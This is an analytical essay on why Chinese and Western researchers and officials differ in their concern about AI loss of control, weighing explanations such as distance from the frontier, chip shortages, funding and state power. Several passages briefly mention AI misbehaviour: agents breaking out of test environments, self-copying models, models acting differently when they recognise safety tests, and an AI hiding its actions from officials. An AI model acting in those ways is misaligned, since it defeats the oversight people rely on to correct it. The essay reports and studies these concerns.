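The text of a comparable lecture from 2018 is public in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told leaders of the national legislature that the debate over AI had an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", and that the devil camp thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also cited a report on malicious uses of AI by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions, and said that general AI was still at its starting stage. Chinese officials were thus hearing about Western warnings from their own scientists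 years before ChatGPT. Tan may have spoken more cautiously than Zheng did in private, or he may have had less to worry about in 2018.

### How ideas reach Chinese regulators

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has studied the less formal routes by working backwards from finished regulations. He breaks each one into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for the source of each. He finds that academics, officials and journalists all shaped the rules.

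Deepfakes are Sheehan's clearest example. Face-swapping videos caught the Chinese public's attention, and between 2017 and 2020 the concern moved through the bureaucracy. Regulators introduced stopgap rules for particular uses while they asked policy analysts and technical organisations to study broader ones. Sheehan calls this process a "policy funnel". Writing for Carnegie, he says that Chinese academics, journalists, companies and state media were "actively digesting international AI debates" throughout the process. The material they adapted ranged from New York City's requirements for transparent algorithms to a deepfake video made by BuzzFeed News.

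This account explains how a professor with no access to the Politburo can still affect the law. He can write about a foreign rule, a journalist can popularise it, and a committee looking for a remedy can borrow it. But the account starts from finished regulations and leaves out the ideas officials rejected, so it can't show how often researchers succeed. Deepfakes were also a danger that anyone with a phone could see, and officials may be slower to act on one they know only from arguments about future systems.

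### What Chinese readers see of Western safety writing

The best evidence on which Western ideas enter this process comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a study from May 2026. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed any of four Western essays:

- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which argues for an American AI Manhattan Project.
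- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that countries could deter each other from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which imagines a race between the United States and China.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay on the risks of powerful AI.

The last two each attracted more than 20 Chinese articles and probably more than a million readers. *Superintelligence Strategy* attracted only six articles. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, faithfully summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out and called him "gentle and elegant", although he describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat.

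About 85% of the sources took no position on what they described. AI Frontiers calls the overall pattern serious and sympathetic engagement. Some of the coverage was sympathetic, but a neutral summary is evidence only that an editor thought the subject would interest readers.

Many Chinese writers also left out what the essays said about China. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the two countries, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* but 18% for Amodei's essay. AI Era published a timeline of *AI 2027* without any of the events involving China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party. The originals are freely accessible in China, so AI Frontiers attributes most omissions to writers and editors, who may have censored themselves or thought their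 readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

The cuts can change an argument. *AI 2027* presents rivalry between countries as one reason people take risks with AI, so a reader of the shortened version may learn that AI could escape control without learning why people would let that happen.

Readership doesn't prove belief either. AI Frontiers counted articles and views but didn't ask readers what they thought. One person who opens five articles adds five views, and someone may read an essay on extinction for entertainment or investment advice. A second wave of articles about *Situational Awareness* appeared a year later because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made money. The study does show that people in China who follow technology can easily find the main Western arguments, so Chinese scepticism about those arguments probably isn't just due to ignorance of them.

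### Are Western warnings marketing?

A company that says its product could destroy the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. *China Daily* accused Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk of wanting to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that Anthropic wants protection from Chinese open-source models. Some Americans also suspect self-interest. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks Amodei wants control over AI more than safety. Song-Chun Zhu has made a related accusation about fundraising.

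This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six months before their shares vest, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Zimubang reports that he was at OpenAI until July, which would make his time at Anthropic even shorter. It would also be strange for Hubinger to promote the company by admitting that it has no plan for superintelligence.

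Researchers don't seem to sound calmer in private, as they should if the warnings were mainly marketing. Coxon says executives tone down their fears for the press. His account alone isn't enough evidence, but most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also saw automated AI research as a severe and urgent risk, and they were speaking to other researchers, with no product to promote.

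The charge is more plausible against Amodei's policy proposals, because tighter chip controls would help his company whether or not he thinks they would make the world safer. A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement. 爱范儿's writer argues that developers who warn of a catastrophe may unintentionally raise their status, because they become both the source of the danger and the authority on it. That is a good reason to want independent evaluators, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

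### Does Chinese silence hide concern?

No Chinese researcher's resignation has had an impact like Coxon's. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, told AFP that China and the United States have similar AI safety problems but that these "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China", according to Gulf News. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi devoted another Politburo session to controlling online discussion in November 2025. Engineers in Beijing who worry about AI safety have reason to keep quiet, and China has fewer safety jobs for them to move to.

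But Chinese censors don't ban the subject. Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun have talked for years about human extinction or machines surpassing people, and Chinese outlets translated Coxon's posts in full. Staff at Chinese laboratories sometimes speak freely too. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level programs that run models on chips, published a blog post about life alongside superhuman AI. He predicted either communism or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control the best technology. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates his description of the communist future, which he cut short, saying he was worried about the censors.

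Liu expects AI to match his work within a year, but he continues because he thinks other companies would build it anyway. Coxon heard much the same reasoning at Anthropic. But Liu mostly feared that Anthropic or OpenAI would control the best AI, and he trusted DeepSeek to share it. The state-owned outlet Yicai covered him sympathetically, and the post was still online five days later. He had criticised American companies and praised his employer, so his case doesn't show what would happen to someone who did the reverse.

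The limits on speech therefore explain some of the silence, especially about Chinese companies and the government. But the silent researchers aren't necessarily worried. Many may think their models are too weak to be dangerous.

### Comparing statements that carry different costs

Suppose 400 of every 1,000 AI researchers in each country are seriously worried about AI. If one in 20 worried Americans speaks publicly but only one in 200 worried Chinese researchers does, the public will hear 20 warnings from America and two from China. Anyone who judges concern by counting warnings will think it is ten times as common in America, though it is equally common in both countries. Silence is almost useless as evidence in either country, because about 39% of the silent Americans and 40% of the silent Chinese researchers would be worried, nearly the same as the 40% of all researchers.

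At American labs where managers encourage talk of recursive self-improvement, researchers may feel the opposite pressure and find it easier to express fear than doubt. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. He knows researchers in both countries, which makes his impression more useful than a count of speeches, though his organisation also works to bring the two groups together.

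A statement deserves more weight when the speaker loses something by making it. Coxon gave up his shares, so his sincerity is easier to believe than that of an executive whose company would benefit from the policy he recommends. In China, timing also matters. Zhang Bo warned about losing control of AI in 2022, before Xi used the phrase in July 2026. A scientist who repeats the warning now may believe it just as strongly, but it is harder to tell because he is also agreeing with the country's leader.

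Comparing what one person tells different audiences helps too. Gao Wen, who gave the Politburo its first lecture on AI in 2018, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on protecting people from the risks of AGI. In 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that worries shouldn't hold back development. People would have counted him among the worried or the sceptics depending on whether they knew only the paper or only that line of the speech.

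## Why the views differ

Public statements probably exaggerate the difference between Chinese and Western researchers, but some of it seems real. Jie Cai, who until recently researched AI safety at Tsinghua University, told the *New York Times* in September 2026 that most people in the local industry ignore the possibility of AI getting out of control. According to Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?* ("How likely is an AI apocalypse?"), Cai said they think the technology is still at a very early stage and focus on its opportunities. Lin (2026) reports in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic") that Chinese developers dismiss American alarm as hypocrisy.

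Researchers and journalists have offered six main explanations, and several could be true at once. Some would explain why people in China worry less about losing control of AI. One would explain why many Chinese scientists think AGI needs a body, and another why so few people there study AI safety for a living.

### Distance from the frontier

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told a company conference in Shanghai that American developers have massive computing power, so they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers can't, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier*. Similarly, some engineers at leading Chinese labs told reporters that the technology is so new that an existential threat seems distant, according to an article carried by Mint.

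More capable models can misbehave in more alarming ways, and the people who test them see it first. A researcher who has watched an agent break out of a test environment will probably take the danger more seriously than one who has only read about it. If this is the main reason the views differ, researchers in any country would probably worry more as their own models improve, and staff at American companies that trail the leaders would probably worry less than staff at the leading companies.

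Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of America's advantage in safeguards. He relies partly on a chart by Concordia AI that plots the safety of 47 models against their capability. He also cites Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, who tests how easily people can trick models into breaking their rules. Gleave found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to trick, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still.

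However, safeguards are an imperfect measure of worry, because a company may lack the money or staff to build good ones. People who fear AI may also choose to work at Anthropic. OpenAI's founders were worried before they had a powerful model, since the company's Charter already contained safety promises in 2018.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that the lag is too short. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If that lag explained everything, Chinese labs in September 2026 would have been about as worried as American labs were in March. By then, Amodei had already published his long January essay on the dangers of powerful AI, and many Western researchers had been alarmed for years. The lag better explains the extra alarm in America after the July attack on Hugging Face.

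Chinese researchers have also found worrying behaviour in models that trail the frontier. Labenz lists a December 2024 paper on AI systems that can copy themselves and a May 2025 paper on models that behave differently when they recognise a safety test. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Chinese companies are also aware of American results. Labenz describes one large technology company that has an AI agent write a daily report on the American safety debate.

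Being behind may reassure people for another reason. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. He said they expect American labs to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can build on that work. If so, Chinese labs might stay calm even after seeing something alarming, as long as they thought somebody else was close to a solution.

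Xu concluded that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can feel the risks too. He also wanted to balance development against risk, but his advice would benefit Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training AI.

### Chips, robots and theories of AGI

Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips influences what Chinese companies think AGI is. If AGI came mainly from software that improves itself, the shortage would hold them back when it mattered most, so they have a strong incentive to favour theories in which computing power matters less. What people think AGI is may also affect how much they fear it.

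The theory that AGI must learn from the physical world suits China, which has a strong robot industry and many factories where robots can practise. Physical learning is also slow, which would give the country time to make better chips. Someone who accepts the theory has less reason to fear a sudden explosion in intelligence, since a robot can't learn to fold shirts a million times faster by running more copies of its software.

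Qian thinks the same reasoning applies in reverse to the United States, which has abundant chips and weaker manufacturing. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Qian doesn't accuse either side of insincerity. She thinks genuine beliefs, shortages and the government's interest in practical uses have probably developed together in China.

A shortage of computing power does not seem to be the decisive reason for Chinese companies' interest in giving AI bodies and physical models of the world. If it were, the companies with the least computing power should be the most interested. Qian reports that the technology giants ByteDance and Tencent have invested more heavily in world models, while DeepSeek, a much smaller company that complains of too little computing power, has concentrated on software and puts robots last.

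The timing also fits poorly with chip shortages as an explanation for the different views. Zhang Bo pioneered embodied AI in the 1980s, and Song-Chun Zhu was arguing for "small data" in America in 2010, long before Washington restricted chip sales. In 2026, Z.ai and researchers at ByteDance turned openly to self-improving software while the shortage continued. Xu said in September that Huawei still couldn't make enough AI computing equipment to meet demand in China.

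A shortage of chips may push Chinese researchers towards any theory in which less computing power can produce more intelligence, whether or not the theory involves a body. This broader version of Qian's argument may hold up better. In Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), H, an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, says that Liang Wenfeng is certain AGI must be "sparse". The human brain uses very little energy, and similarly, only a small part of a sparse model is active at a time. Sparsity has nothing to do with robots, but it is just as attractive to a company that is short of chips.

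### Money and careers

Worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, but ChinaTalk describes it as "more of a hobby" in China. Its writer met many people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but had few ways to do so beyond poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs.

China has plenty of private wealth. Its 539 billionaires have $2.2 trillion, about a quarter as much as American billionaires. But Chinese charities received only $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Relative to billionaires' wealth, American donations were about seven times as large.

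Two laws passed in 2016 help explain where the money goes. Under the Charity Law, charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and they work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Donors mostly support established causes, such as health (37% of donations in 2023) and education (25%). The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under a system overseen by the public security authorities. According to research by Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, cited by ChinaTalk, many non-profits in China went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it from Chinese sources in the years after the law.

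Who donates also matters. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023, while individuals supplied 67% of American ones. A rich enthusiast can fund a strange idea that a company's managers would find hard to justify. Labenz says that essentially the whole Western field of AI safety grew out of non-profits with such patrons.

A ChinaTalk writer estimates that Western donors give AI safety $250–600 million a year. If all that money came from Americans, and Chinese donors gave AI safety the same share of their donations, the Chinese total would be only about $9–23 million. In practice, independent groups in China have almost no money.

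The Chinese state supports most of the safety research that does exist, through organisations that mainly do other work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to specialising in safety. It has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also develops its own models.

In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China. But it began as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua and other institutions, with no budget or staff of its own, so it couldn't hire young researchers.

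Some firms do make money from safety. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that offer to get AI products onto the government's approved list, which already includes more than 6,000 companies. These vendors have much more reason to study the current rules than to study dangers the rules don't cover.

If a shortage of jobs is the main obstacle, China should have more people who care about AI safety than people who work on it, and research should grow quickly wherever somebody pays for it. Both seem to be true. In the 2019 survey, researchers educated in China rated safety at least as highly as their American-educated colleagues but knew less about the field. Chinese universities have since given some of them a place to work. Labenz reports that Chinese researchers published a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 and 50–60 a month by mid-2026. He estimates the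 figure for English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred.

The growth happened while the restrictions on donors were in force, so it also shows that charity isn't the only way to pay for safety research. But university researchers may choose different problems, because they need results their colleagues will recognise. One professor who had published extensively on AI safety told Labenz that people there didn't compare estimates of p(doom) over lunch, and asked whether Americans really did that.

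Money explains less about what people believe. An engineer at a Chinese lab has a salary and can worry about AI without a grant. Western donors began funding safety research because some of them were already worried. Their money then let more people spend years on the subject, which probably spread the worry further.

### The government's power to pull the plug

Silicon Valley fears an AI that nobody can stop. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Straits Times, Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to one by unplugging it, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. Afra Wang told Kuo that Chinese leaders can instantly cut off a whole city's electricity, and thought it unlikely that they could be persuaded to fear something inside a computer.

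Recent history gives them some grounds for confidence. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* points to the government's control of the internet and its lockdowns of entire cities during the pandemic. Labenz adds that in 2023 the government kept companies from launching rivals to ChatGPT for about six months while it wrote standards. He thinks the authorities could also withdraw a dangerous model after its release by pressuring cloud companies, removing the model from download sites and finding unregistered data centres through their electricity use.

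People who trust this power should be relaxed about publishing a model's weights, since they expect to be able to recall them, and Labenz found that many officials and researchers were. But the Chinese government can't recall a model from computers in Brazil or Germany, and he considers this a blind spot, especially for biological weapons that could eventually harm China too. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open models. The description of her interview in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* adds that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would shut others out rather than share what had happened.

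It is reasonable to expect that officials could switch off a chatbot, but that doesn't resolve the concern about loss of control. Officials would have no reason to switch off an AI that hid what it was doing. If they did discover the problem, they might hesitate to cut power to a city whose hospitals depended on it. The pandemic is also a mixed precedent, because lockdowns contained the early variants but failed against a more contagious one in 2022.

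This explanation fits Chinese officials better than researchers. In the 2019 survey, researchers educated in China had only moderate trust in their government to handle advanced AI. People can also believe in an off switch without relying on a powerful state. LeCun, for example, is confident that engineers can contain AI with better sandboxes. There is little direct evidence of what officials think. Afra Wang, a technology writer, was interpreting their views from outside, and no survey has asked them whether they could stop a rogue AI.

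### Frankenstein and harmony with nature

Many people attribute the difference to the stories each culture tells. Liang Fang, who heads AI safety and governance at Concordia AI, told Lily Kuo of the *New York Times* that everything, including AI, comes from nature, so Chinese people see AI as more of a companion than an existential threat. Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026) links this view to the traditional idea of the "unity of heaven and humanity". A Chinese blogger quoted in Kuo's report compared Western fears to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which a scientist's creation turns against him, and said Chinese culture has no such tradition.

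Jen Zhu makes the argument at greater length in *Move Like Heaven, Hold Like Earth*. She says the West thinks of technology through Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. She contrasts him with a woodcarver in the Chinese classic *Chuang Tzu*, who makes a bell-stand so beautiful that people think spirits must have carved it. The woodcarver explains that he fasted, calmed his mind and forgot about praise and reward until he thought only of the work. In her account, Westerners expect a powerful invention to bring conquest and disaster, while Chinese people expect it to fit into a larger order.

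Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the science fiction Western AI developers read when young has shaped them deeply. His example was Iain M. Banks, whose novels imagine people living well alongside superintelligent machines. Books like these would better explain why someone wants to build AGI than why someone fears it.

The views of Chinese philosophers don't fit well with the idea that culture is the main cause of the difference. If it were, the difference should change slowly, affect most people raised in the same tradition, and be strongest among those who know the tradition best. Bertrand (2026) argues in *What's left for us after AI?* that Chinese thought never treated intelligence as the core of being human, so an intelligent machine threatens it less. But Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences whom Bertrand also describes,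 is more alarmed about alignment than most people in Silicon Valley. He thinks that giving AI human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake".

The engineers may know little about traditional Chinese philosophy anyway. Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to base an AI's character on Confucian thought and found nobody who was. One professor replied that his generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy, and said, "We're all engineers." H, the engineer Afra Wang interviewed, loves the American robot drama *Westworld* and reads LessWrong.

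H does see a cultural difference, which Afra Wang calls a "faith gap". He says that China's philosophical establishment doesn't encourage faith in technology, and in 2025 Liang Wenfeng was the only person in the industry he could name who was truly committed to AGI. A year later, Z.ai had put AGI research ahead of short-term returns. The change came so quickly that culture is unlikely to have been preventing such a commitment.

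China's shift on climate policy is another reason to doubt the cultural explanation. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan writes that Beijing long resisted binding limits on emissions because it feared they would slow its economic growth, and some commentators called such limits a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back. Twelve government agencies then spent four years studying the effects of climate change on China. Their 2006 report found that it already threatened the country's food supply and ecosystems. The conspiracy talk ended after 2011, when the government made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan, although Chan notes that censors may have helped end it.

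Official attitudes changed within a few years while the culture stayed the same. Chinese officials accepted limits on emissions only after their own experts had found a danger to China, though a belief in harmony with nature should have led them to do so earlier. If AI follows the same pattern, a serious accident in a Chinese city would change more minds in China than repeated American warnings would.

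### Comparing people with different jobs

Much of the apparent difference comes from comparing the heads of American labs with Chinese officials. After Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026, the best-known Chinese replies came from the foreign ministry and state newspapers. CNA reports that *China Daily* compared the plan to a club that drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. These replies are the Chinese government's response to an American company that wants to limit China's access to chips, so they don't show what Chinese engineers think about loss of control.

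Even careful observers can slip into this comparison. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AGI has always been the anchor for how everybody in the United States sees AI, so Americans respond to each safety incident or mathematical result by asking whether AGI is close. He said China's political leaders don't start from that conclusion. He may be right about them, but President Trump doesn't seem to start from it either.

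Comparing people in similar jobs leads to a different conclusion. Xi has called for stronger safeguards against loss of control, while Trump has called fears of extinction a hoax. Labenz also finds that Xi sounds far more worried than J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, did in a speech in Europe. Among senior scientists, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio have signed the same warnings.

Some of the difference remains among company staff. Many employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter asking for rules to slow AI development, and nobody has published a comparable letter from Chinese labs. According to Concordia AI figures cited by NDTV, only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. Limits on speech could explain some of this silence, but Cai and the engineers at Chinese labs also described people who weren't worried.

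### Three cases that separate the explanations

Several European researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said that they and their coworkers doubted an intelligence explosion, although they live under different governments from Chinese researchers and grew up with different stories. *Frankenstein* is an English novel, so if such stories made researchers fear AI, British researchers should be among the most frightened. London also has paid jobs in AI safety. However, most European researchers have little to do with the leading models, and staff at a few American labs may be the unusual group. The interviews covered too few Europeans to settle the matter.

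Researchers who trained or worked in the United States and now work in China disagree with one another. Andrew Yao, who earned his doctorates in the United States, signed the call to ban the development of superintelligence. Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, calls recursive self-improvement a plain idea. Song-Chun Zhu returned to China convinced that larger language models can't lead to AGI. These men are too prominent to be typical, but they live under the same government and have spent years in the same two cultures, so their disagreements seem to come from different theories of intelligence.

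Chinese official language also became more alarming in 2026. Thorbecke reports that the newest edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about the possibility that it could exceed human control. AI changed that year, while Chinese culture and the charity laws stayed the same and the government kept its power over the electricity grid. NDTV reports that Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials in Beijing, who issued guidelines on rogue agents and drafted a law requiring companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code.

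The officials were reacting largely to American models, so people can become more worried without believing that the danger comes from their own laboratories. Diplomacy may also have affected the framework's wording. The drafters released it in English shortly before Xi met Trump, and Thorbecke thinks they were clearly writing for a Western audience.

The table shows how well each explanation fits the three cases.

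| Explanation | European scepticism | Disagreement among US-trained researchers in China | Harder official language in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Fits most of Europe | No clear prediction | Fits, if incidents abroad count |
| Chips and robots | No clear prediction | Fits poorly | No clear prediction |
| Money and careers | Fits poorly in London | No clear prediction | Doesn't fit |
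| Confidence in the state | Doesn't fit | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
| Culture | Doesn't fit | Fits poorly | Doesn't fit |
| Comparing different jobs | Fits, if American lab staff are unusual | Fits, since nationality is a poor guide | No clear prediction |

### What would settle the question

Three of the explanations hold up, and each accounts for a different part of the difference. Much of the contrast in news reports comes from comparing people with different jobs. Distance from the frontier is the best available explanation for why staff at Chinese labs feel less urgency than staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, although a six-month lag can't account for all of it. Funding explains why China has so few independent safety researchers.

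Resources are plausibly one influence on Chinese theories of AGI, as Qian argues, but the choices of individual companies don't closely fit that argument. Confidence in the state plausibly helps explain officials' views and decisions about open models. Culture is the weakest explanation for how worried people are, though it may affect the words they use.

Researchers could test whether distance from the frontier matters by surveying the same employees of a Chinese lab before and after it builds a model as capable as Mythos, which 80,000 Hours expects within months. If worry comes from seeing alarming behaviour, the employees who test the model should become more worried than colleagues who don't. Following the same people over time would also show whether working near the frontier makes people worried or worried people seek out that work.

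A new AI safety centre at Tsinghua University could be used to test how money affects researchers' opinions. Labenz attended its launch in July 2026 and reports that it plans to send students abroad and bring in researchers from other countries. If it has more applicants than places, someone could track the people it narrowly accepts and those it narrowly rejects. The two groups should start with similar opinions, so comparing them a few years later would show whether paid work changes what people believe or only what they study.

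To test Qian's argument, analysts would need to know how Chinese companies divide their computing power between robots and self-improving software. Her argument would gain support if companies moved their effort towards software when more chips became available. If the proportions stayed the same, belief would be the better explanation.

Culture and the state are hard to separate inside China, but researchers in Taiwan and Singapore share much of the same cultural tradition under different governments. A survey could ask researchers in all three places whether their authorities could shut down a rogue AI at home, and whether anyone could shut down one running abroad. If only those in mainland China were confident that their authorities could do so at home, their confidence would probably come from the state. If all three groups were equally confident on both questions, culture would be worth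 reconsidering as an explanation.
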